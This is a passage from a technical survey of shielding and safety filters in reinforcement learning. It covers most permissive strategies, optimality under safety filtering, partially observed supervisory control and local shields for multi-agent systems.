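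Their algorithm also merges situations that look alike, which lets the shield guard against dangers the agent has not yet met. If it merges too much, it extends bans from dangerous situations to harmless ones. In a small grid world with a second, randomly moving robot, the shield reduced the average number of training episodes with undesired behaviour only from 6,996 to 5,623, and the mean reward of the best controller fell from 0.37 to 0.07. Waga and colleagues think the reward fell because the shield also blocked useful exploration. The grid world was one of the two worst of their seven cases, and in the other five the shielded agents earned the highest rewards.

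### Comparing whole shields

The proof with M′ justifies each block separately. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) compares whole shields by their interference sets. For a given agent, a shield's interference set contains every history at which the agent, if unrestricted, might choose an action that the shield rejects. A shield is minimally correct if it guarantees the specification and, for every agent, its interference set is a subset of the interference set of every other shield with the same guarantee.

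If a minimally correct shield exists, it is unique, except that shields that overwrite actions may choose different replacements. Cano Córdoba proves that the most permissive strategy provides this shield for safety games. No correct shield can accept an action that the most permissive strategy rejects, because such an action leads outside W, some agent would take it, and the environment could then force a violation.

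This argument assumes that play can reach the state in question under the other shield. The thesis defines correctness by the plays that can actually occur, which, read literally, does not guarantee this. The strategy σ₂, which always waits at the dock but would take the shortcut from the aisle, is a correct shield for a cart that starts at the dock, because the cart never reaches the aisle. If an agent would choose the same actions as σ₂, then σ₂ never interferes with it, but σ\* would block its shortcut at the aisle, so σ\* is not minimally correct. The theorem holds if every shield in the comparison has to be safe from all of W and the comparison covers only states in W. Counting only the interventions that actually occur would not fix the theorem, because a shield that never lets the cart leave the dock never has to block a shortcut.

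The thesis also improves on an older definition, which required a shield to allow every run that never violates the specification. A cart that takes the shortcut and reaches the dock safely has not violated the specification, but no safe shield can allow this run, because when the cart chooses the shortcut, there is no way to tell whether it will crash. Interference sets avoid the problem by comparing shields only with other correct shields. Their main weakness, as Cano Córdoba notes, is that they weight every intervention equally, so a slight correction counts as much as an emergency stop.

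### Learning inside a permissive strategy

Wen and colleagues combined permissive strategies with learning two years before Alshiekh and colleagues did. They delete from the game every transition that the permissive strategy does not allow, and the agent learns to maximize reward in the remaining game. It uses a form of Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action in each state, and assumes a worst-case environment. If the permissive strategy is the greatest one, the agent converges to the winning strategy with the best worst-case value.

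In one example, two robots take turns on a 10 × 10 grid, and the controlled robot must avoid a collision. The reduced game keeps all 9,900 positions in which the controlled robot moves next, but only 9,540 of the 9,900 in which the other robot moves next. The missing 360 are the positions in which the robots are next to each other, since the other robot could then move into the controlled one. The most permissive strategy thus amounts to never ending a move next to the other robot.

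In another example, Wen and colleagues measured how permissiveness affects reward and learning time. On a 3 × 3 grid, the robot also had to keep returning to one of two corners, and they varied the limit on how long it could stay away. Raising the limit from 4 to 20 increased the learned strategy's discounted reward from 8.09 to 9.86, close to the upper bound of 10. Learning time rose from 10 to 276 seconds, because a more permissive strategy leaves more to explore.

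In this method the agent learns on the game itself, so the game has to include everything that affects either the reward or safety. Alshiekh and colleagues add that the method does not work with function approximation, such as a neural network that estimates values for states the agent has never visited. Their shield removes both restrictions because it is a separate component whose game contains only what matters for safety. In one experiment, an agent learned the Atari game Seaquest from screen images, while the shield used only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board. The shield depends on correct labels, which here came directly from the simulator. A physical machine would need reliable sensors to provide them.

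### A checklist

Four conditions determine whether a shield is safe and interferes minimally.

| Condition | How to check it | What failure looks like in operation |
|---|---|---|
| No allowed action can leave W | Look up the next state for every allowed action in W, and confirm that W contains no bad state | A violation, perhaps many steps after the mistake, although the environment did nothing unexpected |
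| Every blocked action can leave W | Look up the next state for every blocked action, and confirm that every state outside W is losing | No accidents, but a lower reward and safe states that the agent never visits |
| The shield always allows some action | Search W for a state and label with an empty list | The agent stops, or the software falls back on an unshielded action |
| The model covers what the sensors report | Compare each new label with those that the abstraction allows | The shield stops blocking anything, or allows actions that turn out to be unsafe |

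A program can check the first three conditions on the finite game before training begins. The second is the easiest to get wrong, because a W that is too small can look correct. For example, a faulty program might return only "home" as the winning region for the warehouse. Its shield lets the cart wait at the dock forever and blocks it from driving. This looks correct because waiting never leaves the region and driving does.

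The error appears only when the program checks that the excluded states are losing. It can check this using the order in which the elimination procedure removed them. Each removed state must have a label after which every action leads to a bad state or to a state removed earlier. The crossing has no such label, because the cart can return to "home" after either of the labels possible there, and any other label contradicts the abstraction.

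Empty lists occur in practice. Waga and colleagues compared their shield with an earlier method called safe padding, which treats a state as safe only if every action there is harmless. This rule often left no safe action to offer, and the agent then explored as if it had no shield. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with models whose probabilities are uncertain, similarly requires that, whatever the agent has done within the rules so far, it can keep following them against every adversary.

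The fourth condition concerns the real environment, so checking the game cannot settle it. Observations can reveal errors in a model without ever proving that it covers everything. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies a key limitation of shielding in existing methods' use of a fixed abstraction that they assume is correct. Its framework monitors for violated assumptions during operation, revises the specification with a method that learns logical rules from examples, and computes a new shield. The repair can start only after the unexpected event, which may already have caused harm. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* generates the model automatically from the simulated environment, which avoids the errors of writing it by hand but works only where the environment is itself a program.

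## What a permissive shield does to learning

In the warehouse, an agent that may take the shortcut can earn an expected return of about 9.9 from the dock, while the best safe policy earns about 9.2. Ruling out crashes therefore lowers the best achievable return by about 0.7, with or without a shield. A shield causes a further loss only if the agent ends up below 9.2. For example, a shield that keeps the cart at the dock forever reduces the return to 0. The most permissive shield σ\* causes no further loss if it allows the best safe policy and the agent still learns that policy.

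### Convergence to an unknown limit

Alshiekh and colleagues show that any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges under a fixed shield. They combine the environment and the shield into a product MDP, whose states are pairs of an environment state and a shield state. If the shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions, the product leaves out the blocked ones. If the shield replaces actions, a blocked action has the same effect as its replacement. In both cases, what happens next depends only on the current pair and the agent's choice, so the algorithm's convergence proof still applies.

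The argument requires two conditions. First, the agent must observe the shield's state unless the shield needs no memory. In the water tank, proposing "close" at 95 litres sometimes closes the valve and sometimes does nothing, depending on how recently the valve opened, so the tank does not behave like an MDP to an agent that sees only the water level. Second, the rule for replacing actions must not change over time, though it may pick replacements at random with fixed probabilities.

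Convergence does not guarantee a high return. The argument also applies to the shield that never lets the cart leave the dock, and under that shield the agent converges to a return of 0.

### The optimality theorem

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, determine the limit for the most permissive case. Their safety filters are shields defined directly on the MDP, which may have continuous states, and not on a finite abstraction. A set of states is controlled-invariant if some policy can keep the system inside it forever. Ω\* is the largest controlled-invariant set that contains no failure state. In a finite MDP, it is the winning region W of the game that treats every possible outcome as a move of the environment. The safe actions in a state s of Ω\* are

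A_safe(s) = {a : every possible next state after a lies in Ω\*}.

When the agent proposes an action a in state s, the filter executes φ(s, a). A perfect filter always executes a safe action, and it executes a itself whenever a is safe. The filtered MDP is the environment as the agent experiences it. The agent may propose any action, and each proposal has the reward and transition probabilities of the action that the filter executes.

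The theorem makes three claims:

- The system never fails during training, whatever the agent proposes.
- An algorithm that converges on discounted MDPs with bounded rewards and fixed dynamics also converges on the filtered MDP.
- If the learned policy is within ε of the optimum in the filtered MDP, then running it through the same filter gives a return within ε of the best safe policy in the original MDP.

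The first claim holds because the filter executes only actions that stay in Ω\*. The second follows from the earlier argument of Alshiekh and colleagues, provided the algorithm's usual requirements, such as sufficient exploration, still hold in the filtered MDP. The proof of the third has four steps.

1. In the filtered MDP, the best value V satisfies V(s) = sup [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′)], where a ranges over all actions and s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a).
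2. For an agent that may choose only safe actions, the best value satisfies V(s) = sup [r(s, a) + γ E V(s′)], where a ranges over A_safe(s).
3. The filter never executes an unsafe action, and it executes every safe action at least when the agent proposes it. Both suprema therefore range over the same set, and the two equations are identical. Because γ < 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best values agree.
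4. A policy earns in the filtered MDP exactly what the executed actions earn in the original one. A shortfall of ε in the first is therefore a shortfall of ε in the second.

These steps compare the learned policy only with policies that use actions in A_safe. Oh and colleagues also have to show that no other policy is safe throughout Ω\*. Suppose a policy could avoid failure with certainty from some state outside Ω\*. The states from which it can do so form a set that it never leaves, and adding them to Ω\* would give a larger controlled-invariant set. But Ω\* is already the largest such set, so any action that can leave it carries a positive risk of failure.

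The proof uses maximal permissiveness twice. Step 3 requires the filter to pass every safe action unchanged, and the final argument requires Ω\* to be the largest invariant set. With a smaller invariant set, the agent would still be safe and converge, but only to the best policy that stays inside that set.

### What one needless block can cost

Suppose an environment has a single state and two safe actions, one with a reward of 1 per step and the other with 0.5. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, always choosing the first action gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and always choosing the second gives 5. A shield that needlessly blocks the first action therefore halves the best return the agent can achieve, however long it trains.

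Blocking the second action instead would do no harm. A shield is harmless as long as it allows at least one optimal safe policy, even if it is not the most permissive shield. But its designer usually doesn't know which policies are optimal. The most permissive shield is harmless for every reward function, so engineers can compute it once and reuse it for new tasks if the dynamics and the failure states stay the same.

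In *Safety Through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) use "permissible" to mean something different from "permissive" here. They call an action permissible unless it is known to rule out the optimal return, and their shield blocks non-permissible actions as well as unsafe ones. In the example, it would block the second action if the user had listed it as inferior. This speeds up learning, but a mistaken entry in the list can do as much harm as the needless block above.

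Politowicz and colleagues treat unsafe actions as a special case of non-permissible ones. They assume that an unsafe action receives the lowest possible reward and ends the episode, and infer that it cannot be optimal. That does not follow if ordinary steps also have negative rewards. If reaching the goal takes ten steps at −1 each, ending the episode at once with −2 gives a higher return.

### Assumptions and imperfect filters

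The theorem of Oh and colleagues assumes a perfect filter, which requires knowing Ω\* exactly. A shield built on a coarse abstraction does not meet this condition, so the two-group shield on the six-cell platform could keep the cart from a reward that a safe policy would reach.

Every episode must also start inside Ω\*, since no policy can guarantee safety from outside it. The dynamics, the rewards and the filter must stay fixed during learning. The shields of Waga and colleagues break the last condition because they change as the agent gathers experience. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also updates its shield from new data, and reports that this creates trade-offs between safety and exploration.

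Oh and colleagues say that computing Ω\* exactly by dynamic programming does not scale beyond about six continuous state dimensions. For larger systems, they train a neural network to approximate the filter. The theorem does not cover such approximations, so they test them experimentally.

### Experiments

Oh and colleagues used a simulated two-wheeled car from Safety Gymnasium, a set of standard test environments. In the Goal task, the car has to reach a fixed point without hitting any of four pillars or leaving a square enclosure. In the Circle task, it has to drive around a circle as fast as possible without leaving the enclosure. The agent learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used deep-learning method. Its input consisted of 72 sensor readings in the Goal task and 40 in the Circle task.

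They tried two filters, both with a fallback policy trained beforehand. The value-based filter relies on a neural network's estimate of whether the situation is safe. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car stops within 100 steps. A stopped car is safe in both tasks, so this check guarantees safety.

The two baselines were SAC without a filter, with episodes ending at the first violation, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits expected violations. Each method was run five times, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. The rollout-based filter prevented every violation. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than occurred with either baseline. Final returns with both filters matched or exceeded those of the baselines.

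On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned much faster than plain SAC and ended with a higher return. The filter cannot raise the best attainable return, because an agent without it can follow the same safe policies, so the advantage must come from the learning process. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter concentrated the agent's experience on productive driving, because without it, going fast around the circle often leads into the wall.

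These experiments support the practical recommendation more than they test the theorem. The rollout-based filter is not perfect in the theorem's sense, since it also rejects safe actions after which the fallback policy fails to stop the car in time. Its good results show that a filter somewhat stricter than a perfect one can be permissive enough. Training the fallback policy took two million simulated steps, 20 times as many as were allowed for training on Goal, and the violation counts cover only the later training on the task. For the value-based filter, Oh and colleagues tried several threshold settings and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations, which favours that filter. CPO also used smaller networks, with 64 neurons per layer rather than 256.

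*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* compares agents with and without shields in two small grid worlds, averaging five runs per setting. In the first, the agent has to reach a goal while avoiding an opponent. It earns 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for being caught and −0.01 per step. The shield allows only actions with zero risk against a worst-case opponent, although the real one follows a fixed patrol route. Despite this caution, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal. Without a shield, the agent's reward stayed low and the opponent kept catching it.

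The second grid has slippery tiles next to lava, and its two shields allow a risk of 0.01 and 0.001. With either shield, the agent earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

The first experiments with classical shields, by Alshiekh and colleagues, gave similar results.

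| Domain | Learning method | What the shield prevents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid | Q-learning | crashes, and more than two consecutive steps on a bomb | faster learning with the shield; an unshielded agent with large penalties missed the maximum reward |
| 15 × 9 grid | Q-learning | crashes into walls or a moving opponent | one shielded variant found the optimal path |
| Car driving around a block | deep Q-network | crashes into walls | faster learning and no crashes; the unshielded car still crashed at the end |
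| Seaquest | deep Q-network | running out of oxygen, surfacing too early without divers | no change in performance |
| Water tank | Q-learning and SARSA, a related method | overflow, running dry, switching too soon | optimal policy with or without the shield, but sooner with it |

All the shielded agents in the 15 × 9 grid could take the optimal path, but only one variant found it. That agent submitted a ranked list of three actions and received no penalty when the shield rejected one. A longer list speeds up learning because the agent can update its estimates for up to four actions in one step. Agents that proposed one action at a time or received penalties settled on worse paths. A penalty for rejected proposals does not make the optimal path less valuable, since the agent can avoid the penalty by proposing safe actions. The worse paths therefore probably reflect incomplete learning, which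 a theorem about behavior in the limit does not rule out.

### Model errors at the edge of the winning region

The most permissive strategy lets the agent go up to the edge of W, where a small error in the model can cause a violation. The water-tank shield, for example, allows the valve to open at 93 litres. If the real inflow can reach 2.4 litres per second instead of 2, three seconds of inflow can raise the level to 100.2 litres and overflow the tank.

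Whether the agent goes near the edge of the safe region depends on the task. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) study both cases in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. The best position for an agent balancing a pendulum or a quadrotor is well inside the safe region, but when an agent looks for the shortest path around obstacles, the best safe policy takes it close to them.

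Designers can add a safety margin and keep the theoretical guarantees if they put the margin into the model or the requirement before solving the game. For example, allowing for an inflow of up to 2.5 litres per second lowers the opening limit from 93 to 92 litres. The new shield is the most permissive one for the stricter game, and the optimality theorem applies to the policies that satisfy the stricter model.

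Adding the margin to the finished shield can leave it without any permitted action. Suppose a designer keeps the original tank shield but also blocks every action that could raise the level to 99 litres. The shield still lets the valve open at 93 litres, and two seconds later the level can be 97, with the valve required to stay open for one more second. Keeping it open could raise the level to 99, and closing it would break the three-second rule. Solving the game again with 99 litres marked as bad avoids this, because the new shield lets the valve open only at 92 litres or below.

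Several groups build in safety margins from the start. Oh and colleagues count coming within 2 centimetres of an obstacle as a failure. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) uses a conservative approximation of the system's dynamics and reports a safety rate of 100 percent. Cano Córdoba also used a conservative model in driving simulations and found it good enough to enforce the safety requirement, but the model needs tuning for each application.

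*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests replacing unsafe actions with ones that lie inside the safe set by a small learned margin. The margin applies only to replacements, so an agent could still choose actions at the edge of the safe set. None of these works measures how much a given margin reduces return or how many violations it prevents, so choosing its size still requires judging how wrong the model could be.

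### Repeated overrides

An agent trained without a shield may keep proposing unsafe actions after one is added, and the repeated corrections can make the system oscillate or get stuck. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) gives an example with a filter that keeps a system inside a disk. With the original controller, the system could get stuck at two points on the edge of the disk, one of which attracted it from a region of starting points. After training with the filter in place, no such points appeared and every trajectory reached the target.

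Training with the shield lets the agent learn how corrections affect its reward, but it may keep proposing blocked actions because an unsafe proposal receives the same reward as the safe action that replaces it. For this reason, Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield active after training. Oh and colleagues' theorem also covers only policies that run through the same filter. In *CBF-RL* (2025), a robot policy trained with a filter learned quickly and safely but performed markedly worse without it. A policy trained with both the filter and a safety term in the reward could still reach the goal when the filter was removed.

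With continuous actions, such as the force of a motor, equal rewards can also slow learning. A filter typically replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, so a force slightly above the limit and one far above it have the same effect. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. Many algorithms improve a policy by following the slope of its estimated value, but for unsafe actions that slope is zero in the direction back to safe ones.

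A filter can be treated as part of the environment or built into the policy. The best attainable value is the same either way, but learning can differ. In experiments with TD3, an algorithm that learns deterministic policies, building the filter into the policy gave clearly worse results on three of four tasks unless the design included a correction for aliasing. With A2C, which learns random policies, both designs gave identical results.

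A common correction is a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and the executed action. In principle it does not lower the best attainable return, since the best safe policy can propose only safe actions and incur no penalty. An agent that explores by adding random noise may still be penalized if its best action is close to the edge of the safe set. With A2C, penalties clearly improved results on the pendulum and the quadrotor, helped slightly with managing a building's energy use, and made navigation around obstacles slightly worse. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the last result to the difficulty of balancing safety against performance in that task, and to how well A2C already did without penalties.

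Classical shields that list the permitted actions avoid aliasing, because the agent never proposes a blocked action. But lists are not always the best choice, since replacing unsafe actions worked better in the benchmarks of *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* than masking them or projecting them onto the nearest safe ones.

The number of overrides is a poor measure of how permissive a shield is. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) uses a shield that intervenes only in states where a verifier could not certify the robot's policy. The shield prevented all violations with few overrides. Indoor navigation could have a smaller certified region than outdoor navigation and still need fewer overrides, because the number of overrides also depends on how often the robot enters uncertified states and which actions its policy proposes there.

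### More actions to explore

A more permissive shield gives the agent more actions to try. In the two-corner experiment by Wen and colleagues, looser limits raised the reward but slowed learning. Comparisons with unshielded agents cannot show how much permissiveness slows learning, because even the most permissive shield removes some actions. It can therefore speed up learning compared with no shield, while a stricter one would speed it up further.

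Removing actions tends to help less as data accumulate. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shields that tolerate some risk, with agents that learn from a fixed dataset. The shields helped most when data were scarce, and with large datasets the agents did about equally well with and without them. But the loss from blocking a good action persists however much data the agent has. In the two-action example, a shield that allows only the worse action removes the need to explore but fixes the agent's return at 5. An agent with both actions available could take the worse one for its first 20 steps and still earn about 5.6 in that run, and 10 in every later one.

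A designer can also start with a strict shield and widen it during training. The current state stays inside the region where the shield works, because the larger region contains the smaller one. Other changes can leave the current state outside the new shield's region, so *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* keeps the old shield until the new one covers the current state. If the final shield is the most permissive one, the optimality theorem applies once that shield is in place, provided that the learning algorithm converges from any starting estimates.

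## Safety with hidden information or several agents

The proof that every safety game has a most permissive strategy assumes a single controller that sees the current vertex and makes all the system's moves. If the controller sees less, or if several controllers share the moves, a safety game can have several maximal strategies and no greatest one.

### A press that cannot see its parts

Suppose a press handles one part. Event a admits a glass part, event b admits a metal part, and event c then closes the press. The only bad outcome is closing the press on glass. A weight sensor shows that a part has arrived, but not whether it is glass or metal. As in the framework of Ramadge and Wonham, the supervisor enables a set of events and does not choose which of them occurs.

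With a camera, the supervisor would have a most permissive strategy. It would enable a and b, and then enable c only after b. This allows the strings {ε, a, b, bc}, where ε is the empty string and the sensor's signal is left out. Without the camera, a and b look the same, and the supervisor has to choose:

- It can enable only b and then c, which allows {ε, b, bc}.
- It can enable both a and b and then block c, which allows {ε, a, b}.

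Both supervisors are safe. A supervisor that allowed every string either one allows would have to enable a and b first and then c, because bc is one of those strings, but it would then also allow the illegal string ac. Each supervisor is maximal because it lacks only one legal string, and adding that string would also allow ac.

The general result concerns a property called observability. Let L be the set of all strings that the system can produce, and K a set that contains every beginning of its own strings. Yin and Lafortune (2014), in *A General Approach for Synthesis of Supervisors for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*, call K observable if, for any two strings s and s′ in K that look the same to the supervisor and any controllable event σ,

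sσ ∈ K and s′σ ∈ L together imply s′σ ∈ K.

A supervisor can achieve exactly the language K if and only if K is controllable and observable. Unions preserve controllability, which is why the supremal controllable sublanguage exists, but they do not preserve observability. If a and b look the same to the supervisor, the set {ε, b, bc} is observable because it contains no other string that looks like b. Its union with {ε, a, b} also contains a, so it would have to contain ac to be observable.

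In *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013) trace the failure to the test for each set, which ignores strings that only the other set contains. They replace it with a stricter test, relative observability, that compares strings within one fixed larger set. Unions preserve relative observability, so a largest solution exists again. In the press example, a natural choice for the fixed set is {ε, a, b, bc}, the best behaviour with a camera. The set {ε, b, bc} now fails, because a belongs to the fixed set and looks like b. This rules out the only supervisor that ever closes the press, and the largest solution is {ε, a, b}.

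Normality, an older and even stricter property, is also closed under unions, but it does not let the supervisor disable events it cannot see. If admitting glass to a plant were forbidden, for example, such a supervisor could not keep the glass out. Relative observability lets the supervisor disable unseen events, and Cai and colleagues obtained larger behaviours with it than with normality in examples involving guideways and automated vehicles.

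### Choosing one of several maximal supervisors

Yin and Lafortune represent all safe supervisors in one structure, the All Inclusive Controller. It is a game on information states. An information state is the set of states the system could be in, given what the supervisor has observed. At each information state, the structure lists every set of events the supervisor can enable without losing the ability to guarantee safety.

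In the press, the first list contains {a, b} and all its subsets. If the supervisor enables both events, the next information state is "glass or metal", where it cannot enable c. If it enables only b, the next information state is "metal", where it can enable c. Enabling the larger set at the first step therefore leaves the supervisor fewer choices at the second.

One way to obtain a maximal supervisor is to choose, for each information state, a safe set of events that is not contained in any other safe set there. In the press example, this method enables a and b and then keeps the press open. Yin and Lafortune (2016), in *On Maximal Permissiveness in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems*, call such solutions greedy and point out that enabling fewer events now may allow more later. They give an algorithm that tests whether a supervisor is maximal and, if it is not, constructs a strictly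 larger one. Repeating this produces a maximal supervisor if the process ends, but they leave open whether it always does. One difficulty is that some maximal supervisors make different decisions on different visits to the same information state, so the information state may not be enough memory.

A designer can also specify behaviour that the supervisor must allow. *On the Maximally-Permissive Range Control Problem in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems*, by the same two researchers, uses this required behaviour as a lower bound to choose among the maximal solutions. Requiring bc in the press would select the supervisor that admits only metal. *Synthesis of Maximally Permissive Supervisors for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* treats the harder case in which the controlled system must also always be able to complete its task.

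All of this requires a lot of computation in the worst case. For n states and m controllable events, the All Inclusive Controller can have 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ states. With 20 states and five controllable events, that is about 35 million. The time bound for testing maximality grows as 2²ⁿ⁺²ᵐ, which is about 10¹⁵ in the same example. Far fewer states may be reachable in play.

### A shield that sees the agent's action

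A shield in the press would observe which action the agent takes, so it would not have to choose between the two supervisors. It would block c after a and allow c after b, thereby permitting all of {ε, a, b, bc}. In supervisory control terms, every controllable event is now observable, and Yin and Lafortune note that a greatest solution exists in this case.

Their earlier paper gives an example of two vehicles approaching an intersection. The controlled vehicle can drive at speed 2 or 3, to which a disturbance can add at most 1, and its position is measured only to within 0.5. The other vehicle always drives at speed 3, and its position is known exactly. Although the measurements are imprecise, the supervisor observes every speed command, and Yin and Lafortune find a unique most permissive solution. In the worst case, the controlled vehicle has to stay at speed 2 and let the other one cross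 first.

A shield handles the remaining uncertainty by tracking the set B of states that the system may be in. After an action u and an observation z, the new set is

B′ = {s′ : some s in B can move to s′ under u, and s′ can produce z}.

These sets are the positions of a new safety game, in which a set is bad if it contains a bad state. The usual elimination procedure computes the winning region, and the shield allows u in B if every possible next set lies in that region. No safe strategy based on the same observations can allow more, because every state in B is consistent with what the shield has observed and a strategy must be safe for all of them. Allowing more actions does not make B less precise, because the shield observes which one the agent takes.

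For example, suppose the cart starts somewhere in cells 1 to 3 of the six-cell platform, and its sensor reports only which half of the platform it is on.

| Possible cells | If the cart moves left | If the cart moves right |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | blocked, because it could fall from cell 1 | cells 2 and 3 remain possible, or the sensor reveals cell 4 |
| 2, 3 | cells 1 and 2 are possible | the sensor distinguishes cell 3 from cell 4 |
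| 1, 2 | blocked, because it could fall from cell 1 | cells 2 and 3 are possible |

At the start, the shield blocks a move to the left even if the cart is in cell 3, where the move would be harmless. Any safe shield with this sensor must do the same. After two moves to the right, the shield can determine the exact cell and allow every harmless move from then on.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to partially observable MDPs, where the agent's observations may not reveal the state. The agent can maintain a belief, which assigns a probability to each state. The belief's support is the set of states with positive probability. Whether a belief is winning depends only on its support, so, as with fully observed MDPs, the shield needs only the possible transitions, not their probabilities.

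Carr and colleagues define a shield so that it may return an empty set of actions, and they warn that a shield designed only for avoidance may block every action. They use shields that also keep a goal reachable, which rules out dead ends. By contrast, the most permissive shield always allows at least one action inside the winning region.

Agents that received the support as an additional input but had no shield still took unsafe actions, because safety depends on what can happen next as well as on the past, which the support summarises. Agents with a shield were safe and usually learned faster. Carr and colleagues could later phase out the shield and keep the improved performance, but safety was then no longer guaranteed.

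The computation is again exponential in the number of states. A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible supports, which is about a million for 20 states and about 10³⁰ for 100. Deciding whether a winning policy exists is EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can avoid exponential time in every case. Practical methods give up some permissiveness. Carr and colleagues compute their shields with the method of *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020), which searches for a large winning region, but not necessarily the largest.

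Two later papers reduce the size of the problem. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) computes winning regions in factored form for large models. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses sub-shields that limit the size of the support. With 100 states and at most three states per support, only 166,750 supports would remain. This limit can make a shield stricter by blocking safe actions that would lead to a larger support.

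### Two agents choosing sides

Two robots meet in a corridor, and each must choose the left or right lane at the same time. They collide if they choose the same lane. A joint shield, which controls both robots, allows only two of the four action pairs, (left, right) and (right, left).

The robots could instead have separate shields and no communication. If the first shield allows a set A₁ and the second a set A₂, the robots may choose any pair in A₁ × A₂. They are safe only if these sets do not overlap, so each set contains exactly one lane. There are two solutions, each allowing one pair: the first robot goes left and the second right, or the reverse. Combining the lanes that each robot may use in the two solutions allows all four pairs, including both collisions. Each robot lacks information about the other's choice, just as the supervisor of the press lacks information about the part.

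Adding lanes lets independent shields allow more pairs of choices, but still fewer than a joint shield. With four lanes, a joint shield allows 12 of the 16 pairs, while independent shields allow at most four, by reserving two lanes for each robot.

Brorholt and colleagues use a similar example to explain their local shields, which see only some of the system's variables. Two agents start at 0, and each may stay there or move to 1. The system is unsafe only when both are at 1. A local shield without assumptions has to treat its agent's position as unsafe if any position of the other agent would make the joint state unsafe. The table compares how many joint actions different shields allow in these examples.

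| Example | Joint shield | Best independent shields | Ways to choose the best | Local shields without assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 2 of 4 | 1 | 2 | none exist |
| Four lanes | 12 of 16 | 4 | 6 | none exist |
| Not both at 1 | 3 of 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The choice among the best independent shields affects how much reward a learner can earn. If (left, right) earns twice as much as (right, left), choosing the (right, left) convention loses as much reward as the needless block in the earlier two-action example.

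### Assumptions between local shields

Brorholt and colleagues avoid the problem of missing local shields by dividing responsibility in advance. Each agent has a local requirement, and the requirements together imply the global one. The agents are in a fixed order, and each may rely only on the requirements of earlier agents, which prevents circular reasoning. In the last example, the first agent could be required to stay at 0 and the second could have no requirement, which would allow two pairs instead of one.

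To compute a later agent's shield, the method first restricts the whole system with the most permissive shield for all the earlier requirements. It then projects the result onto the variables that the later agent sees and solves a safety game there. No agent runs the most permissive shield itself. The earlier agents' local shields may be stricter, but together they cannot allow anything it forbids, so the later shield is safe whichever local shields the earlier agents use.

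The main test is a line of cars in which each agent sees its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them. Every second, each agent brakes, keeps its speed or accelerates. All distances must stay between 0 and 200 metres. There is no local shield that considers only the car ahead, because the car behind could cause a crash that leaves both cars stationary and beyond control. Such a shield does exist if each car can assume that the car behind will not hit it.

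Local shields took far less time to compute than a joint shield. With three cars, two of them controlled by agents, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a joint shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 percent complete. After they reduced the maximum distance to 50 metres, the joint shield took 78 minutes and the local ones took three seconds. For the full 200 metres, one local shield took 6.5 seconds, and they reused it for all nine agents in a line of ten cars.

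They say that a joint shield may permit more behaviour than local shields, but do not measure how much more. For example, a joint shield could let a car move closer to the agent ahead when that agent is not going to brake in the same second, whereas a local shield must always assume that it might brake.

Their learning results do not fill this gap, because all the shielded agents used local shields. The experiment scores driving by the sum of the distances between cars, and lower is better. Random driving under the shields scored 71,871. Training the agents one after another reduced this to 26,435, whereas a single policy for all nine barely improved on random driving. That policy had to choose among 3⁹ = 19,683 joint actions, so the extra options of a joint shield might have helped it little. An unshielded method reached 16,854, but its cars drove so close together that they risked crashing.

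In a second test, ten chemical production units had to avoid overflowing, and the two that supplied consumers also had to avoid running empty. One of those two could not guarantee its supply alone, because its external provider could not meet the highest possible demand. Brorholt and colleagues therefore required that no unit run empty, which is stricter than the original specification. Computing the local shields took less than a second. Training the units one after another gave a cost of 172, compared with 292 for a single shielded policy and 291 for the best unshielded one.

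A person still has to find suitable local requirements, which Brorholt and colleagues describe as an art. Communication can replace some of these requirements. If the first robot in the corridor announces its lane before the second one chooses, the second robot's shield can block just that lane, and both safe pairs of lanes become available again. Among the methods that Brorholt and colleagues review, factored shields divide the state space between several shields. Agents join and leave these shields as they move, but the division saves little when many agents interact. Dynamic shields merge when agents come close, but they look only a fixed number of steps ahead and so cannot guarantee safety indefinitely.

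## Liveness objectives and why no strategy is most permissive

In the warehouse, the most permissive strategy σ\* allows the cart to wait at the dock forever, which is safe but useless. A liveness objective requires something to happen eventually, so no finite part of a play can violate it. A reachability objective requires play to visit a target at least once, and a Büchi objective requires it to visit a target infinitely often. A co-Büchi objective allows only finitely many visits to a given set. In a parity game, each vertex has a number, and the system wins if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even.

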